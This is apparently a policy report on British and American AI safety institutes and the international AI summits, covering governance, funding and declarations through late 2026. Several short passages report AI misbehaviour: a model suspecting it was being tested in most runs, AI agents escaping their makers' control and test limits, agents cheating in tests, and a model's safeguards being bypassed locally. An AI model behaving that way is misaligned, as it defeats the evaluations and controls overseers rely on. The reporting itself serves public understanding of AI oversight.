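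In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) set out the government's position that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not look to law alone. He compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect children in mills but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. He said this began to change in 1833 with a factory inspectorate of four people. He concluded that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and presented AISI, with its "over a hundred exceptional technical experts", as one of them. The comparison also weakens his case, because the inspectors of 1833 had an act of Parliament behind them and a right to enter mills, while AISI, though it has far more experts, has no right of entry.

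The government is pursuing a related law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and outside IT providers. The bill covers organisations that might suffer an attack, rather than the developers of the AI that might carry one out. Once it passes, a water company will have to report a serious cyberattack within 24 hours, but AI developers still have no such duty.

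The lack of a statute also affects Parliament's oversight of AISI. When AISI finally answered the Business and Trade Committee's request for a meeting, it proposed a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), told AISI's director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". The delay may simply have been due to disorganisation in a busy summer. But an act setting up AISI could have required it to report to Parliament regularly. Without one, committees rely on requests and on the minister.

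### Burnham's institute

When Burnham took office in the week of 20 July 2026, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote that he would have to balance domestic priorities with growing geopolitical tensions. AI soon became part of both. By the autumn, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, was asking Burnham in the Commons about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). Burnham acknowledged risks to national security.

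Burnham had already given AI more weight in government by giving Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. On 30 November he announced an AI Cabinet Committee, a standing group of ministers that he will chair himself. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the committee is meant to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. AISI's findings should now regularly reach the ministers who can act on them. But those ministers will weigh the findings against the case for growth, and a later prime minister can dissolve the committee as easily as Burnham created it.

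It is unclear which department AISI now belongs to. In April 2026 techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) still placed it in DSIT. Since Burnham's reorganisation, Narayan has worked for two departments: the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. AISI's website still described the institute as part of DSIT on 30 November, but that is probably out of date. AISI is most likely now part of the new business and science department. The Cabinet Office probably takes a close interest too, since it announced the institute's change of leadership in September.

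Leung gave up her full-time posts as AISI's technology chief and the prime minister's adviser at the end of the month, for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office said that Burnham would appoint a new adviser in due course. AISI thus lost its most senior technical manager and the direct link to the prime minister she had provided, while the White House was blocking its access to American models. Henry de Zoete, the director, and Nate Burnikell, the research director, remained in charge.

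### The letter of 29 November

It was soon clear that AISI was still in touch with the prime minister. On Sunday 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter on the growing risks. Burnham asked them to publish it, and it appeared the next afternoon, the same day he answered questions from the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees.

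De Zoete and Burnikell were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They wrote that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Their evidence included company figures reported in Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026). At Anthropic, AI led 26 percent of research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares.

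De Zoete and Burnikell argued that as companies hand more of the work to AI, development speeds up, people have less time to assess each new model, and their ability to monitor the systems weakens just when they need it most. They added that nobody knows how to make sure that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI's own tests also worried them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suspected in 85 percent of runs that it was being examined, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

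The directors also described how fast AI's cyber abilities are growing. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that AISI first found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved faster still.

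They were much less sure of their conclusion than of the trends. "We believe, though remain highly uncertain," they wrote, that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, and that the consequences could be serious. They did not hedge their statement about the present state of the science, that no known method guarantees a model's behaviour. They said nobody has good evidence that current techniques will work, but did not claim that those techniques will fail.

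Burnham read the sentence to the MPs, including its caveat. He was firmer in his own words, saying the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", and he used the letter to support the international agreement he wants from the G20 next year. He had taken up standards for advanced AI in September, so the letter strengthened a policy he had already chosen.

Few government research units can expect a prime minister to read their conclusions aloud to Parliament, and AISI has probably never had more influence. But Burnham chose to make the letter public, and it helped his case. AISI has no legal duty to publish such advice, so a future prime minister could keep an inconvenient letter private.

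## What happened to the American institute after the change of president?

The American institute survived the change of president in January 2025 and still tests models. But by November 2026 it had been renamed twice, it had no permanent director, its officials were reporting informally to the White House, and its budget was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. President Trump became much more interested in AI over the same period, so neglect does not explain these problems.

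### A mandate that one signature could end

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 gave AI safety tasks to the Commerce Department and NIST, its standards agency. The department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST that week to carry them out. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress, so it was a fast way to start, but the next president can cancel it just as fast. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He used an order entitled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

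The institute survived the revocation because the Commerce Department had created it on its own authority and Congress kept funding NIST. But the revocation removed the presidential instructions that the institute existed to carry out, along with the basis for the one compulsory measure of 2023, the reporting requirement for developers of the largest models. The institute remained a small office with no statute of its own, under a president who had just called the policy behind it harmful.

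Before the change of president, the institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not require results to be published and left out the other frontier companies. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki-style page and so a weak source, dates the agreements to August 2024 and puts the membership of the institute's research consortium at more than 280. The institute had also tested models jointly with its British counterpart and hosted the first meeting of the Network, which links the government institutes.

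Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, the month in which the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

### From "Safety" to "Standards"

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and stay inside NIST. That month, NIST (2025) described it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the federal government for testing and joint research.

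SSTI, an American nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reported the institute's new list of tasks, which began with security guidelines, voluntary standards and voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's page for the institute under its present name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives a fuller list. The staff are to lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. They are to compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for back doors in the foreign ones. They also represent the United States abroad, where they are to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and secure American dominance of international standards.

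Some people who wanted a strong institute were relieved. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation that the core mission was continuing under a new name, and took this as a sign of bipartisan support. That view was reasonable with respect to testing, since the institute kept its home and its agreements and continued to examine models for the misuse risks that had worried governments at Bletchley Park.

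Other parts of the mission did change. The focus on "demonstrable" risks is narrow for a body founded largely because of what future models might do, and loss of control is not on the list. The duty to resist foreign regulation is even further from the founders' aims, because it requires the people who test American models to defend the companies that make them. When British ministers renamed their own institute, they kept its research on controlling AI systems and did not ask it to lobby.

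The renamed institute, CAISI, remained active, and the administration did not seem to intend to abandon it. Trump's AI Action Plan gave it the job of working with leading American developers. It also evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, agreed to help the government's purchasing agency assess the AI it buys, and studied how AI agents cheat in tests.

### Two directors in four months

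In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, and removed him four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that observers attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman who wrote to Lutnick about the institute in August, also said many people believed this. Both accounts rely on other people's opinions, but the administration's later treatment of Anthropic makes the explanation plausible.

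Chris Fall replaced Burns in late April. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, and he resigned from CAISI on 20 July (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). The Commerce Department confirmed his departure without giving a reason (Quartz, 2026), but a department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for only seven weeks, also became acting head of CAISI.

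Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The post was still vacant on 8 November, 16 weeks after the resignation, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

### What the institute stopped publishing

The Associated Press reported that the institute (CAISI) had stopped publishing its research. In May, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explaining why. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

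Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, a Republican, was the first to object. On 30 June he asked the administration to let CAISI resume publishing research, in a letter his office announced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd (2026) argued that the research helps American companies that build models and the benchmarks for them, so withholding it has a commercial cost. He evidently thought the decision lay with the White House, since he addressed the letter to two officials there, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and only copied Lutnick, whose department houses the institute.

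The institute still published some work. In July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (NIST, 2026). According to the assessment, the model seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but anyone running it on their own computers could get round its safeguards. That month the institute also published the joint study with its British counterpart, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A report on GLM-5.3 followed that model's release in August. In October the institute and other agencies, including the NSA (2026), America's signals intelligence agency, issued guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. On 24 November, after the Associated Press report, the institute released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. Uplift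 is the extra help that a model gives a person, for example someone trying to build a weapon.

The Associated Press put it too broadly. The public has lost something more specific and arguably more important: government findings on the AI systems that most Americans use. Every model named in NIST's list of the institute's announcements since Trump took office is Chinese, including GLM-5.2. The last published test of an American model on that list is a joint one with Britain from Biden's time.

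Even the reports on Chinese models now cover less. In a letter publicised in *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in these models. The omission is odd because one of the institute's official tasks is to examine adversaries' systems for malign foreign influence.

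### Testing moves to the security agencies

Meanwhile Trump was building a second system for testing models, led by other agencies. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The process is voluntary and begins with classified tests of a model's cyber abilities, which determine whether the arrangement covers it.

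The order gives NIST a minor role. As printed in the Federal Register (2026), it puts the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security in charge of securing the release of frontier models, in consultation with NIST and others. The NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, act for two of the secretaries. The Congressional Research Service lists the NSA first among the designers of the classified tests and does not include NIST among them. It names NIST only as one of six bodies drawing up a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models.

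This division of work seems sensible because testing whether a model can break into military networks uses secrets that a standards agency does not normally hold, and CAISI's remit covers only unclassified evaluations that it leads. But the public will not see the classified results. The Congressional Research Service adds that major developers might decline to take part, that the review might be too short to find the risks, and that the agencies have to pay for their new duties from existing budgets.

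Implementation did not go smoothly. On 4 August, three days after the deadline for the tests and the voluntary framework, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) called haphazard. The senators asked what standards officials used to judge whether a model was a national security risk.

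### The September pact and the Super Intelligence Force

By September, the president himself was paying attention to the subject because of reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control. On 29 September he met the heads of large technology companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of SpaceX, along with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. He then announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which he called "morally binding".

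TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) sets out the pact's terms. The companies promise to have internal controls that keep their technology behaving as intended, and to make repairs quickly when it does not. They will also work with external auditors, who check those controls and whether models break into other systems. Companies face no penalty for failing to do any of this, and they can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private.

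The commitment to outside auditing goes further than anything Trump had previously asked of the companies, and a chief executive who has signed it in public may find it awkward to refuse an audit. But a company that can choose its auditor doesn't have to use the government's institute. According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Vice President JD Vance presented this approach as a deliberate choice to work with companies rather than regulate them. The administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies keep their commitments.

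On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. So within two weeks CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The change had little to do with the institute itself, and its official aims stayed much the same.

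On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. It is a federal task force that coordinates the administration's approach to AI (The American Bazaar, *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy*, 2026). Its membership is unusually senior for a Washington policy group. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

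The Force is meant to put the administration's accord with six frontier developers into practice. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If he does, the organisation's work will be close to CAISSI's, since helping industry write voluntary standards is one of the institute's main tasks. The industry body would presumably have far more money than the institute.

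### Officials move toward the White House

A week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House as well, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leadership closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

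According to a senior Commerce official cited in the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the institute jointly six months earlier, around April, the same month that Burns arrived and left and Fall arrived. If the account is right, two White House officials were helping to run the institute during Fall's three months as director, and the October transfers only extended an existing arrangement.

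Two former government officials then told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. Critics quoted in ABC News's version of the story fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be in charge. Others thought closeness to Trump might bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

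The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned a report on AI risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and would ensure continued American leadership for the benefit of the American people. The statement is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the president is ignoring AI, but it does not address the worry about independence or contradict the two former officials.

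### The money, and a bill to make the institute permanent

Congress gave the institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about as much as it got in March 2024. Prices and the cost of testing have risen since then. The Associated Press reported that the institute gets about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart. That ratio matches the British institute's planned £60 million a year, before the extra money Burnham's government promised in October.

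On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would give the institute a statutory footing, which neither it nor the British institute has had, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the current sum, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Even if it appropriated the full amount, the six-year total of $120 million would be less than Burnham's October Budget alone added to the British institute's funding.

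The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the figure "insufficient" for everything the institute would have to do. He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million a year and to remove a cap on how many top technical experts the institute could hire, but withdrew both, saying that nobody yet knew the right numbers. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also favoured more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill's later progress.

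The institute thus has more support in Congress, from both parties, than one would guess from its budget. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and backing, even though the institute tests its models. Congress has not faced a deadline or a fight that would force a vote.

After the November elections, Democrats take over the majority in January, and the technology industry coalition Chamber of Progress has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends in early January lapses and has to be reintroduced. The committee's Democrats all voted for this one, so the new majority should not be hostile to it, but it could still stall. Obernolte is also drafting a wider law with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts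 Democrat, that would make the institute permanent but also override many state AI laws, which is much more contentious.

The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October. Five weeks later, the Associated Press still gave the institute's allocation as $10 million, so it had evidently not received an increase yet.

### Weaker, or closer to power?

Washington was still interested in AI safety during the institute's troubles. In the same months that the institute lost two directors and its freedom to publish on American models, Trump ordered pre-release testing, put his intelligence chief in charge of AI policy and had company heads sign a safety pact. In September the White House even wanted the American government to test new models before Britain could see them, so it must have seen some point in testing.

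The administration's defenders can say that the institute's work has been promoted. Officials who work close to the president can get a worrying result within hours to someone able to act on it, whereas a unit several layers down in the Commerce Department might take weeks. Reuters notes that CAISI still has a role in the administration's plan for testing frontier systems before deployment. Trump has also shown he is willing to restrict a model, which no British prime minister has done.

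This argument is right about the function but much less convincing about the institute. If closeness to the White House were strengthening CAISSI, it should have gained a permanent director or a larger budget by now, and it has neither. Its new managers also decide how the administration treats the companies whose models it tests. The administration has quarrelled with Anthropic but relies on the goodwill of the whole industry, so it has reasons to prefer some results over others. The institute's staff may still be reporting honestly, but outsiders cannot tell because the results on American models stay inside the government.

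The arrangement is also fragile because the June order, the Force and the institute's informal reporting line all depend on Trump, much as the original institute depended on Biden's order. Trump's successor could undo all three on the first day in office.

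## What became of the summits that began at Bletchley Park?

The summits have continued since the British government that started them left office, and more countries sign their declarations than ever. Twenty-eight countries signed the first in November 2023, and 90 signed the one in New Delhi in February 2026. But by then the text no longer mentioned the catastrophic risks that Sunak had invited governments to discuss. Governments that still wanted an agreement about those risks sought one outside the series, most visibly at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron held in Paris in November 2026.

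No treaty or permanent office links the summits. Each host chooses the name, guests and agenda, so the meetings differ considerably. The fifth has not yet taken place.

| Summit | Host's aim | Who came | Final text | Signers | Missing | What it set up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Agree on the risks of frontier AI | Ministers, some leaders, the US vice president, company heads | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | None | The scientific report; plans for government testing |
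| AI Seoul Summit, 21–22 May 2024 (South Korea with Britain) | Combine safety with innovation and inclusivity | Leaders by video, then ministers | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China | Company safety commitments; a plan for the Network |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 (France with India) | Promote open, inclusive AI and attract investment | Heads of state and government, the US vice president | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | United States, Britain | Investment pledges |
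| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 16–21 February 2026 | Spread AI's benefits to more countries | Heads of state, ministers, company heads | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | None of the leading AI powers | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools and skills |
| Geneva AI Summit, 21–22 June 2027 | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | High-level guests expected | – | – | – | – |

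### Did the subject change, or only the names?

The summits' titles suggest a steady shift from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* describes a similar shift, from existential risk at Bletchley Park to innovation and security in Seoul, economic and social impact in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. The Paris and New Delhi declarations fit this account, but the Seoul declaration doesn't.

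Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, and Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol led the leaders' session by video, according to The Korea Herald's *AI Seoul Summit adopts declaration on safe, innovative, inclusive AI*. The summit's title no longer included the word "Safety", and the leaders now described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". But their ministers described the dangers more precisely than anyone had at Bletchley Park. They recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Australian Department of Industry reproduces the leaders' and ministers' texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

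They also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and to define the abilities that could create such risks. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. This is the closest the summits have come to a common limit on what developers may build. Having innovation and inclusivity on the agenda evidently did not prevent a sharper text on safety.

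The Paris summit nine months later broke with the earlier ones. Its declaration offered nothing concrete on AI risks or safety, according to Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary*, a set of slides from Victoria University of Wellington. It did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at Bletchley Park had commissioned and whose first full edition had just appeared. It also omitted the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose.

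The discussions at the Paris summit matched its official statement. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, describes discussion of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats or company safety frameworks hurriedly arranged their own events in hotels around the city. Delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. According to RUSI, there was also little discussion of the harms AI was already causing, which critics had accused the Bletchley Park summit of neglecting. Much of the attention went to investment. Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion European fund.

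By the New Delhi summit, governments had dropped the words "risk", "safety" and "frontier" from their declaration, which uses "voluntary" ten times (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The signers organised the text around seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, energy efficiency, science and wider access to AI. They recognised the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures" under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". They mostly "take note of" the summit's new ventures, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and an international network of scientific institutions, a diplomatic phrase that acknowledges a proposal without endorsing it.

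Counting words is a crude test, because officials also talk in private at summits and "trustworthy" AI can cover much of what engineers mean by safety. But governments negotiate these texts line by line, so they did not accidentally leave out a subject that 28 countries called potentially catastrophic in 2023. The summits therefore did shift away from safety, though later than their titles suggest. "Action" is also an odd name for the Paris meeting, since governments and companies had promised more specific actions in Seoul.

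### The companies' promises in Seoul

The Seoul summit's most durable product was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from the United States, China, Europe, the Middle East and elsewhere signed on 21 May 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced them jointly. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, divides them into three outcomes. The companies were to identify and manage the risks of their frontier models, be accountable for doing so, and be suitably open about it with outsiders, including governments.

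In practice this meant that each company would publish a safety framework, in which it names the dangers it will test for, sets the level at which it would consider each risk intolerable, and explains what it will do as a model approaches that level. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below these thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, companies without a framework were to publish one before the Paris summit, which gave them a little under nine months.

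That deadline makes the commitments unusual among the summits' promises, because anyone could check whether a company had met it. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

But a published framework is a modest achievement, because each company chooses its own thresholds and can revise any it finds inconvenient. All 16 companies could keep the promise with different limits. The ministers' planned thresholds might have fixed this by setting a common standard.

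There was already some reason to doubt such promises. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley Park to let outsiders test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cited a Politico report, from the month before the Seoul summit, that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) that access. When the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, it was told that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". AISI's access later improved, and the four developers may simply have been slow to work out the details.

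### Why Washington and London refused to sign in Paris

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris statement on 11 February 2025, for almost opposite reasons. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counts 58 signatory countries, including China and India, which co-organised the meeting. ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI*, an Indian report, gives a total of 60 countries and organisations. The two figures agree if the second includes the European Union and the African Union Commission.

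Britain objected that the text lacked enough "practical clarity" on global governance and did not properly address the harder questions about national security. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that JD Vance, the American vice president, told the delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back, and spoke of AI's "countless revolutionary applications". Because the statement was not binding, Vance was objecting to the general move toward regulation more than to any clause.

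Critics of the statement thus included people who wanted much more regulation and people who wanted less. Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted much more. Knott quotes his complaint that the statement "completely ignores" the consensus that governments had reached at Bletchley Park on systems smarter than humans.

Britain's explanation for refusing to sign in Paris fits what its ministers did next. Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle renamed the British institute and tied it more closely to security. The explanation fits less well with Britain's decision a year later to sign the New Delhi Declaration, which is no clearer about global governance and does not mention national security. Britain should have refused to sign that text too if these gaps were sufficient reason to refuse in Paris.

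The American record is easier to understand. The New Delhi text contains only voluntary measures and praises those led by industry, so the Trump administration had little to object to. Britain, like the United States, refused to sign in Paris and signed in New Delhi. This doesn't prove that Britain was following the American lead, since ministers may have decided that a second refusal would look rude to India or achieve little. But the American position may have mattered more in Paris than the British government admitted.

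### The Paris Call of November 2026

Macron returned to the subject 21 months later, on 9 November 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped the limits of tests in Britain and the United States. He convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, some at the Élysée Palace and others by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a very different text from the one issued at the 2025 summit. The meeting was not part of the summit series, although it had the same host and city as the 2025 summit.

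The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), in the version published by the Dutch government, returned to the concerns of 2023. It committed its signers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to dangerous misuse and "loss of control". They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for material such as testing tools. Policymakers promised secure channels for whistleblowers, and developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The developers' promise therefore applies before release, a period that the British system of voluntary testing covers poorly.

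The signers also said they were building on the G7's Hiroshima process, a UN Security Council meeting in September and a recent Finnish initiative. They named only one part of the summit series, the companies' commitments in Seoul, and left out Bletchley Park, the 2025 Paris summit and New Delhi.

The list of signers changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also named ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and four civil society groups, among them Yoshua Bengio's organisation LawZero. On 10 November the Dutch government listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but only nine companies, dropping Sakana AI without explanation. In the French and Dutch versions, the participants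 also agree on the urgency of "verification", incident reporting and risk management, but the Canadian version leaves out verification.

Britain's signing of the Paris Call was a small change of course. *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026) reported that in September Burnham's government had not signed the Finnish-led declaration, which called for humans to keep control of AI and for compulsory measures before a model's release. The Paris Call cites that declaration but does not repeat its demand for compulsory measures.

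The missing signatories weaken the Paris Call more than its wording does. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, so Washington was willing to listen. But without Google, the Call lacks one of the three companies with the strongest public models.

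CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call is too weak, and the text supports this. The signers set no dates for the framework, the repository or anything else, and no common limits on risk. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements, so a company that already lets outsiders test its models can continue as before. On incidents, the signers saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

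One sentence is much firmer, committing the signers to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". If governments set demanding standards, a company that broke them would break a public promise as well as risk trouble with its own government. But the promise is only as strong as the standards, and Britain, for one, has so far avoided making any compulsory for frontier developers.

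Companies have since made further pledges outside the summits. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that signed ten "Dumfries House Principles" on responsible development, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland two months earlier. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted the principles. Google signed them less than a month after staying out of Macron's declaration.

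### Was it worth widening the agenda?

One argument for a wider agenda is that most countries have no company capable of building a frontier model. Their ministers have little to contribute to a discussion of how to test one, but they care a great deal about access to computing power, skills and electricity. Before Bletchley Park, Chatham House hoped the process would give such countries influence, and the New Delhi summit did more towards this than any earlier one. It was the first held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Russia and Ukraine both endorsed its declaration, as did Iran and Israel. So did the United States, which had refused to sign the one in Paris. If governments ever need to agree on something urgent about AI, they will at least have a meeting that nearly all of them attend.

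The objection is that leaders have only a day or two, and they will spend it on the host's agenda. In Paris they spent it largely on investment, while the people who had come to discuss dangerous models were in hotels across town. It is also easy to collect many signatures for a text that requires nothing of the signatories. In New Delhi, ninety countries agreed that AI should benefit everyone, which few of them would have disputed before the summit.

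The wider agenda does not fully explain why the Paris text was less substantial. The ministers in Seoul also discussed innovation and inclusivity at length, yet they produced the most exact account of severe risks in the series. Between Seoul and Paris, the United States changed presidents, and the new administration disliked the vocabulary of AI safety. France wanted to show investors that it welcomed business. Either of these could have weakened the text even if the guest list had stayed the same.

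A harder problem is that the United States and China, which both accepted a text about catastrophic risk at Bletchley Park, have not done so together at any of these meetings since. Of the two, only the United States signed in Seoul and only China signed in Paris. Both signed in New Delhi, where the text left out such risk, and neither signed the Paris Call, which took it up again. Widening the agenda kept both countries in the talks, which is worth something, but it has not yet brought them to agree on catastrophic risk, the subject for which Sunak convened the first summit.

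### A series without a secretariat

Unlike most long-running international negotiations, the AI summits have no permanent office to keep the documents, chase late reports and remind each new host what the last one promised. The Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes how hosting passes from one country to the next. In January the Swiss government announced that it was willing to host, had secured the money and had prepared its offer with India, but it left the final decision to the gathering in New Delhi. There, in front of Narendra Modi of India and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, confirmed that Switzerland would host.

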